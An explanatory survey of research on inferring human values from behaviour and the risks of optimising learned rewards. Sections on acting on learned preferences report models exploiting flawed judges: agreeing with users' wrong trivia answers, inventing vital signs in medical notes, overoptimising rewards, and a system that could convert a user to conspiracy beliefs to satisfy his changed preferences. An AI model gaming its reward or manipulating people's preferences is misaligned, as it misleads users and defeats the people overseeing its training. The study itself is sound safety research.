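In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes her reasoning and all her biases and mistakes. Her policy is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if the planner produces that policy when given that reward function.

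Suppose the smoker can either smoke or abstain each evening, and she always smokes. At least three explanations are compatible with this:

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | What would serve her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Giving her cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Keeping cigarettes away from her |
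| Indifferent: smokes whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes any difference |

All three explanations predict every cigarette she smokes, and watching her in other situations would not help, because each can be extended to cover whatever she does there. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. Their one-line proof is that for any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be.

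In the smoking example, ignoring ties, either smoking or abstaining has the higher reward. There are four possible planners: rational, anti-rational, always smoke and always abstain. She smokes in four of the eight combinations, and smoking has the higher reward in two of those four. If all eight were equally probable at first, seeing her smoke would leave the probability that she values smoking more than abstaining at one half.

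If a person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, her choices alone do not determine whether her values are inconsistent. She could be fully rational, with a reward of 1 for choosing a over b, b over c, or c over a. Or she could rank a above b and b above c, but make a mistake whenever she compares c with a.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. In physics the choice hardly matters if the theories make identical predictions. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. Engineers could use either that theory or general relativity. But two accounts of someone's preferences can predict the same behaviour and lead to very different results if a machine acts on them. A commenter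 points out that an AI might conclude that a person is mistaken to drink coffee, or that she is mistaken to avoid heroin because she would want it once she had tried it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by description length, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They show that some bad explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

1. Take any compatible planner and reward. A short program can compute the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward, so describing the policy takes at most slightly more than describing the pair.
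2. Given the policy, another short program can construct a planner that always produces it and add a reward of zero. It is just as easy to construct a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives a third pair.
3. The descriptions of all three pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than that of the simplest compatible pair.

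We can also reverse the signs in the intended explanation, which correctly separates her values from her mistakes. Replacing her reward with its negative, and her planner with one that reverses the sign again, predicts the same choices and makes the description only a few symbols longer. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer her real values to their exact opposite.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these operations take only short programs. Someone could design a language that describes the intended pair with a single symbol, but they would already need to know which pair was intended. A reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the version submitted to a 2018 conference, asked for upper bounds on the extra program lengths, because the results would be less meaningful if those lengths were large.

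Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than the three bad ones. For example, people will pay a different amount for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to specify its size in each case. Opinions about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and a description of the policy does not settle which opinion is right. If the conjecture is right, a learner that favours simplicity will favour the wrong explanations. In the usual version of this preference, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. If the conjecture is wrong, the intended pair may be as simple as the bad ones, but a learner still can't identify it by favouring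 simplicity.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the time a program takes to run does not rule out the indifferent planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three bad pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

The theorem is about a learner whose only assumption about planners is that simple explanations are more likely. People assume much more when they interpret each other. If a friend trips on the stairs, almost everyone agrees that he did not want to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, since the theorem applies to human observers too. They call these assumptions normative because they are about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and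 hope that a few would let a learner infer the rest from data. Shared assumptions could still be wrong, but a learner that adopted them would at least understand people roughly as they understand each other.

Human psychology also narrows the options. A planner that finds the best action in every situation and then does the opposite is easy to define, but it is a poor description of how anyone thinks. Looking inside the planner could rule out other explanations. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. She stays in, either because her cards suggest that she will win and she wants the money, or because Bob's confidence suggests that she will lose and she wants to flatter him. Her decision uses the cards in the first case and Bob's behaviour in the second, so an observer who could see which one she used would know what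 she wanted. The observer would have to know what the processes in her brain represent, the difficulty that Armstrong's critics raised about his synthesis of partial preferences.

### Building in known biases

If researchers know which errors a person tends to make, they can include those errors in the planner. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue rewards that are close in time. Their model also allows for random mistakes, and it distinguishes naive people, who do not foresee that they will give in to temptation, from sophisticated people, who do.

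In one example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Her route makes little sense if she simply wanted a doughnut, but it does if she is naive about temptation and set out for the café without foreseeing that she would give in when she passed the shop.

For example, suppose she divides the value of a meal by one plus the number of minutes until she gets it. A doughnut is worth 6 to her, the nearest shop is two minutes away, and the café is five minutes away in another direction. When she sets off, the doughnut's discounted value is 6/3, or 2. She chooses the café only if its meal's value divided by 6 is more than 2, so the meal must be worth more than 12. After three minutes she passes the second shop, where she can get a doughnut immediately, so its value is not discounted. She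 stops only if the café meal's value divided by 3 is less than 6, so the meal must be worth less than 18. We can therefore infer from her walk that she values the café meal between two and three times as much as a doughnut, even though she ate the doughnut. A model without this bias would have to treat her route as random error.

In another test, an invented walker ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café once, by a longer route that avoided temptation. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café. When they showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. This is weak evidence that people and the model interpret the walks the same way, since the true figure could be below half. The test also only measures whether the model's inferences match people's, because nobody knew what the walker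 valued.

### Learning the biases from data

A wrong assumption about someone's biases can be worse than no assumption. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses it. She probably underestimated the work. But a learner that assumed she overvalued immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

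Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, but this is not enough, because an anti-rational planner can also be the same in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal. Under the second assumption, they first trained the network to imitate a rational planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

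Tests of these methods used simulated agents moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. For agents that planned perfectly, the table shows the share of actions predicted correctly on new grids and the share of the maximum possible reward earned by acting on the inferred values.

| Method | Actions predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned planner that starts out rational | 63.6% | 88.5% |
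| Learned planner with no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The best predictor was almost useless as a guide to what the agents wanted. It presumably stored information about their goals in a form that only its own planner could use. The exact planner's accuracy is low partly because several actions in the grids are often equally good, so it may choose a different one from the agent.

The assumption of a rational planner worked well here because the agents were rational. When agents chose actions at random, with better actions more likely, the exact planner earned 8.7% of the possible reward. Its average over 12 kinds of agent, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, was 72%, compared with 85–90% for learned planners that had one of the two further assumptions. Shah and colleagues still conclude that neural networks were not yet accurate enough as planners, and that learners need some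 knowledge of human biases. They did not test the methods on real people.

### What uncertainty and mistakes reveal

People reveal more about their values when the right decision is not obvious. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let the loss be c for treating a healthy patient and 1 − c for failing to treat a real heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) with treatment and (1 − c)q without, so the doctor should treat the patient when q is at least c. If her threshold for treatment is a 10% risk, c is 0.1, which means she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

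If tests always gave a certain answer, doctors with very different values of the threshold c would make the same decisions, so a learner could predict every decision without finding out anything about c. When some cases are uncertain, the learner needs to see at most ln(2/δ)/(pε) decisions to estimate c, where ε is the allowed error, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and p measures how common patients with risks near c are. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and about 185 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, the learner needs ten times as many decisions, even though the decisions are no harder to predict.

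The doctor does not have to be perfectly rational. She might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, but make the best decisions she can with them. If the learner knows which measurements she uses, the same bound holds. If it does not, it can still recover c under additional conditions, but the number of decisions it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Laidlaw and Russell assume that she prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones, which rules out the anti-rational explanation.

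Some mistakes are informative too. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent would move away from a dangerous hole wherever the larger reward was. An optimistic person heads for the larger reward despite the risk, so a learner that knows she is optimistic can infer which reward is larger.

People may also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. A commenter on Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* imagines a small child who puts a cricket in her mouth and cries. After many attempts, she reliably picks a cupcake instead. If we assume that people learn from experience, her later choices are better evidence of what she wants than her first one.

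Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how much an observer can infer from someone like this in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Suppose first that her average regret approaches zero, so she does almost as well as if she had always taken her best option. An observer can do nearly as well by copying her previous choice each time. But the observer cannot recover the rest of her values. For example, if she always watches thrillers, she has no regret whether she dislikes all other films or likes them just as much.

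The observer can learn more if she makes worse choices less often. Suppose she comes to choose each type of film with a probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how consistently she picks better options. This is called Boltzmann rationality, and with two options it is the Bradley-Terry model. If β is 1 and she eventually watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, then the reward for thrillers is ln 2 ≈ 0.7 higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than for westerns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover all the rewards, up to an additive constant, as her own estimates of them improve. The observer has to know β, because the same choices with a β of 2 would imply differences half as large.

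### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Even if a learner knows exactly how someone plans, unlimited data may leave several rewards possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which rewards remain possible for several kinds of data. If the learner observes optimal behaviour, it cannot distinguish between rewards that make the same actions optimal. If it observes a Boltzmann-rational person, it can narrow down the rewards further, but two kinds of change to the reward would not change her behaviour.

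One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Φ can assign any number to each situation, and γ is the factor by which she discounts the future at each step. Each addition cancels part of the one before, so their discounted total depends only on where she started. They therefore do not change which actions are better.

The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. Suppose a commuter lives in a city where it rains half the days, and has to decide how to travel before she knows the weather. Cycling is worth 4 to her if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and the bus is always worth 3. Since cycling is worth 2 on average, she takes the bus more often. A learner could equally well conclude that cycling is worth 2 in any weather. This does no harm until she moves to a city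 where it rains one day in ten. Cycling is now worth 3.6 to her on average, but the learner still values it at 2 and recommends the bus.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in a new environment, a reward that fits all the old data could give that action any average value. In the original environment, the remaining uncertainty usually doesn't affect which actions are best. It does when the reward is learned from comparisons without noise, because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. Knowing that someone prefers a to b and b to c doesn't tell us whether she would prefer b for certain or an equal chance of a or c.

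Noisy comparisons can reveal more, because under the Bradley-Terry model they also reveal the size of each difference in reward. If the person compares every possible sequence of events, including single steps, unlimited data determine the reward for everything that can happen. This holds only if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Nobody has an exact model of how people choose, so it matters how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong et al., 2022) proves that small biases in behaviour can, in the worst case, cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. It also proves that, under assumptions it describes as reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The paper supports these results with experiments on simulated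 and human data.

Both can happen in the Bradley-Terry model. If someone chooses x over y 99% of the time, the inferred difference in reward is about 4.6. If a slight bias raises this to 99.9999%, the inferred difference becomes 13.8, although their behaviour has changed by less than one percentage point. The inferred difference grows without limit as the percentage approaches 100. But if all the percentages stay between 10% and 90%, a change of one point shifts it by at most about 0.11. Inferred rewards are therefore least reliable for choices that people almost always make the same way, which may include those based on their strongest moral convictions.

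### Predicting answers and recovering weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, consider a person whose utility for each option is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. They compare learning to predict which of two options she prefers with learning her weights.

If her answers contain no noise, the learner can predict them after a number of random comparisons at most proportional to (m + ln(1/δ))/ε, where m is the number of features. But it may be unable to infer her weights from the same data. Suppose she compares pairs of flats, and one flat in each pair is both larger and cheaper. She always picks that one, whether she cares only about size, only about price, or about both. The learner can predict these answers perfectly, but it can't tell how she would trade size against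 price, so it doesn't know whether she would prefer a large flat or a cheap one.

Noise helps here if it follows the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose size and price are each scored from 0 to 1, and one flat is better than another by 0.2 on size and 0.8 on price. She will choose it 55% of the time if she cares only about size, 69% if she cares only about price, and 62% if she weights them equally. With enough answers, the learner can infer her weights from these percentages. With more features, it needs comparisons that vary enough to separate the weights.

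A learner that can choose its questions does not need noise. With two features, it can ask about a trade-off that divides the possible weights in half, keep the half that fits her answer, and repeat. Six answers are enough to find the weights to within one percentage point. In general, Ge and colleagues' method needs a number of questions proportional to m log(√m/ε). The learner can handle noisy answers by repeating each question. The method still assumes that more of each feature is better and that she chooses by the weights she really holds.

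The guarantees from PAC and agnostic learning, regret bounds and universal consistency cover only prediction. Exact identification of a person's pattern of choices gives the learner more, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even with complete information about everything she would ever do. Inferring her values from that information requires an assumption about her planner that her choices alone cannot establish.

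If the smoker says that she wants to quit, her statement is also behaviour, and an indifferent or anti-rational planner could produce it too. To count it as evidence of her values, a learner has to assume that people often know what they want and mean what they say.

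## Acting on a learned preference

Even if a learner predicts a person's choices well, a system that acts on those predictions can serve her badly. PAC and agnostic guarantees cover questions that come from the same distribution as the training data. A system goes beyond that distribution when it searches many options for one with an unusually high score, and that score may be high only because the learner is wrong about the option.

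### How acting multiplies errors

Suppose options come up with probabilities P(x), and the learner misjudges a share ε of them. When a system acts, they come up with different probabilities, Q(x). If no option becomes more than C times as frequent, then Q(x) ≤ C·P(x) for every x. Adding up both sides over the misjudged options gives

error when acting ≤ Cε.

An error of 1% can therefore grow to 20% if C is 20. It reaches this limit when every misjudged option becomes 20 times as frequent.

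Suppose a system draws 1,000 options at random and picks the one with the highest score. It can then pick an option up to 1,000 times as often as a single random draw would, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. If the learner mistakenly scores the worst 1% of options above all the others, the system avoids them only if none is among the 1,000, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten options, the system picks a bad one 9.6% of the time, close to the bound of 10%.

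Overestimates do more harm than underestimates. A learner that scored 1% of the good options too low would do little harm, because the system would pick another good one. But if the mistakes are overestimates, keeping the risk below 5% with 1,000 options requires the learner to overrate no more than about one option in 20,000. Compared with an error of 1%, that takes about 200 times as much data under the realizable bound and 38,000 times as much under the agnostic bound. Even then, the agnostic bound limits only the excess error.

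The penalty that RLHF applies for moving away from the original model limits C, but not always by enough. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to the original model's probability times e^(βr), where r is the learned reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which bad responses are rare but an automated judge scores them higher than good ones. If 1% of the original responses are bad and the judge scores them one point higher, they make up 60% of responses when β is 5 and 99.6% when β is 10.

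*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how training against a fixed learned reward almost always keeps raising that reward, while people's real satisfaction rises for a while and then often falls, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

### When a small error keeps the loss small

Regret here means how much less true reward the system earns than it would by behaving in some better way. The theorems assume that a true reward exists, so they don't apply directly to a person with cyclic preferences.

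*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves a version of the simple bound for numerical rewards. The system's average learned reward differs from its average true reward by at most C√L, where L is the mean squared error on the training distribution. C is the root mean square of Q(x)/P(x) under that distribution, so a few options can become much more frequent without making the bound useless. C is also at most the product of one factor for new kinds of request and another for new kinds of response. If these factors are 3 and 10, the difference is at most 30√L. The bound requires that every response the system gives could have appeared in the training data.

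*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the regret from picking the best of N responses. The bound has two parts. One falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows in proportion to ε√N, where ε is now the root-mean-square error of the reward model, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated response. In the paper's tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

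They also show that low error is not enough without coverage, meaning that the original model already gives good responses often enough. If the ideal behaviour is to give one particular response, and the original model gives it 1% of the time, their coverage coefficient C is 100. For some problems, no method can have regret below ε√C/4, however many responses the system samples. With ε at 0.01 and C at 100, that bound is 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

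A reward can fit people's comparisons as well as possible and still lead to terrible behaviour when people judge a step by where it leads. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example that works like a queue for a concert. Standing in the queue has a true reward of −1 at each step, but it leads to the concert, which has a large reward. People who take the concert into account rate joining the queue above staying at home. The best-fitting reward then equals the long-run value of each situation, up to a constant, so it is high for the queue itself. A system that maximises this learned reward stays in the queue forever and earns a true reward of −1 at every step, although it could have earned a positive average by going to concerts.

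### Mistakes with different costs

An error rate counts all mistakes alike, so a learner with the lowest possible error rate may still make the most harmful mistakes. Suppose an assistant has to choose between two simple rules for three equally common kinds of situation. One rule is wrong only about birthday presents, and the other only about medicine. Both have an error rate of one third, and the assistant could not tell which rule is better from correct answers about individual situations, however many it had.

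*Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) proposes questions that cover k situations at once. With k = 2, the assistant can ask whether the person would rather it got the medicine right and the present wrong, or the reverse. The learner uses the answers to estimate how much is at stake in each situation it has seen, as a fraction of the largest stake. It then picks the rule that does best according to these estimates.

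The excess loss of this method has two parts. One depends on the number of situations in the sample and the complexity of the class of rules, as in ordinary learning. The other is at most proportional to 1/k times the share of sampled situations that the best rule gets wrong. If some rule gets every situation right, the second part is zero and the stakes don't matter. Bhatia and colleagues prove that otherwise no learner can improve on the 1/k rate in the worst case. With ordinary comparisons, where k is 1, the excess loss can stay large however much data the learner has.

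For n situations, the method needs a modest number of questions, proportional to n log k, but each question becomes harder as k grows. Few people could reliably compare two lists of 50 decisions, and Bhatia and colleagues leave open how much bias and noise such questions would add. They also assume that the person has a utility for each decision and that these utilities add up across situations.

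### Asking about what the system now proposes

If a system's choices take it away from the training data, developers can collect new comparisons of the options it now proposes, refit the reward and train again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a test of four such rounds on small language models, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting from the original model each time worked best. Models that had already overoptimised were hard to repair by further training.

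Labeling only a model's typical responses can miss the rare ones that cause trouble after training. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore choose which responses to label before training starts. For each response, they find the highest probability it could have under a model trained on any reward sufficiently close to the current judge's. They then sample responses in proportion to these probabilities, a method they call envelope sampling. No other sampling method achieves a lower worst-case value of C.

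In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief. It gave the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time, but training against a judge that rewarded agreement would raise this to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on typical answers, but it was 2.1% with 256 labels from envelope sampling.

In another experiment, a judge that rewarded complete medical notes encouraged a model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. When Dandapanthula and colleagues revised the judge's instructions using eight typical notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they used eight notes from envelope sampling instead, the share fell to 1.0%. Another language model supplied the reference judgments, so the results don't show how physicians would rate the notes. The theory assumes that the judge's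 scores are close to the true ones, which developers usually can't check.

Developers often build comparisons by sampling N responses and pairing the best with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) finds that a larger N separates good responses from bad ones more clearly but leaves fewer comparisons among middling ones.

New comparisons help only if they bring the fitted reward closer to a stable target. In the noisy running example, they can make its top choice cycle through the three options. Suppose a system has 100 answers comparing a with b, 100 comparing b with c, and none comparing c with a. The fitted reward ranks a first, so the system proposes a and collects answers comparing it with c. If the person's answers keep their usual proportions, the fitted reward ranks c first after 200 of them. The system then proposes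 c, and after another 200 answers comparing c with b, b ranks first. After 300 more comparing b with a, a is first again. Each round corrects a false prediction about the current favourite, but the recommendation never settles.

### Acting on a pessimistic estimate

A system can choose the option with the best pessimistic estimate of reward instead of the one with the highest estimate. If it estimates one treatment's value at 0.8 ± 0.05 and another's at 0.9 ± 0.4, it picks the first, because the low end of that range is 0.75 and the low end of the other is 0.5. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, this worked much better with the larger of two sizes of reward model. Using the lowest score offers no protection when all the models overrate the same option.

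Huang and colleagues' method doesn't need an uncertainty estimate for each response. It samples N responses and chooses among them at random, giving each one a weight of

max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where r is its learned reward, λ is a cutoff that makes the average weight equal to 1, and β sets the degree of caution. A response's probability rises only in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the cutoff, so no response can become enormously more frequent than it was originally.

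With the right β, the cautious method's regret is at most proportional to ε√C, which is the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. Picking the best of N can't always achieve this. When C is small and the reward model's error falls by a factor of 1,000, the cautious method's guarantee also improves by a factor of 1,000, but the guarantee for picking the best of N improves by a factor of only about 100, even with the best choice of N. The cautious method's guarantee also doesn't get worse as N grows. But setting β correctly requires knowing the reward model's average error and how well the original model covers good responses. The cautious method may also pass over an excellent option because the option is unusual.

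### Deferring to the person

A system can also decline to decide when its data leave the answer open. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give a method for new questions that may come from any distribution, including one that an adversary has chosen. The learner has labelled old questions and can see the new ones without their answers:

1. It finds a hypothesis h that fits the old questions.
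2. It looks for another hypothesis that agrees with h on almost all the old questions but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. It declines every question on which the two disagree, and repeats the search on the rest until it finds no such hypothesis.

The true target also fits the old questions. If it differed from h on many of the remaining new ones, the search would have found it, so h is right about most of them. For example, if two moral codes agreed about holidays but not about medicine, a system that had learned only about holidays would decline questions about medical care.

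Goldwasser and colleagues limit the learner's errors on the new questions and the share of old-style questions it declines. Both limits are necessary because, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out, a learner that declined every question would make no errors. There is no fixed limit on how many new questions the learner declines, and it may decline them all if they are nothing like the old ones.

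The learner also needs more data than when the distribution stays the same. With VC dimension d and n examples, errors and refusals add up to roughly √(d/n) instead of d/n. For rankings of ten options learned from 10,000 examples, the total is 3% instead of 0.09%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The guarantee is much weaker if no hypothesis is exactly right. If the best hypothesis has an error rate of η on both old and new questions, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below a constant times √η. If η is 1%, the combined rate could be around 10%.

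For a person with the noise-free circular preference, the rankings (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b) fit equally well, but they disagree about every pair. A learner that declined whenever the rankings disagreed would decline all three questions, even though she answers each one the same way every time. Asking her again wouldn't help, because no ranking in the hypothesis class fits all three of her answers.

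### When the system changes what the person wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that influence the preferences they are supposed to satisfy, a case that the results on drifting targets leave out. In its main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob currently values each showing at −100, but would value it at +100 once he believed the theories.

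Suppose the system runs for three days, a day without conspiracy theories is worth 0 to Bob as he is now, and one showing is enough to convert him. Whether the system serves him depends on which of his preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Show them every day | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences at the start | −300 | 0 |
| His preferences on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
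| His preferences at the end | 300 | 0 |

Bob's preference is stable after the first day, so a learner could identify it exactly, predict all his choices, and meet every standard of successful learning. It could have done the same with his original preference if it had never shown him a conspiracy theory. Convergence therefore does not show that the learner has served him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find problems with all of them. Counting current preferences, as recommender systems do when they maximise clicks over time, can reward a system for making people easier to please. Counting final preferences can do the same. RLHF resembles this second standard because people judge a response after it has had a chance to persuade them.

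Counting only initial preferences can prevent people from changing their minds. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist and later lost interest, the system would try to convert him back. This standard doesn't even rule out influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life it led him to.

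Making the system short-sighted helps in some cases. Converting Bob brings a net benefit only from the third day, when each day is judged by his preferences on that day, so a system that doesn't look that far ahead has no reason to convert him. But a system that looks only one step ahead will show people clickbait, because it ignores the trust it loses later.

Under one standard that Carroll and colleagues propose, a system may act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the system could only do nothing. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but the same numbers could apply to someone who hates exercise until she gets used to it, and many people would want a coach to push her through the first day. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the influence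 seem desirable. Even complete knowledge of what each version of a person wants, and of how one turns into another, would not determine which version the system should serve.
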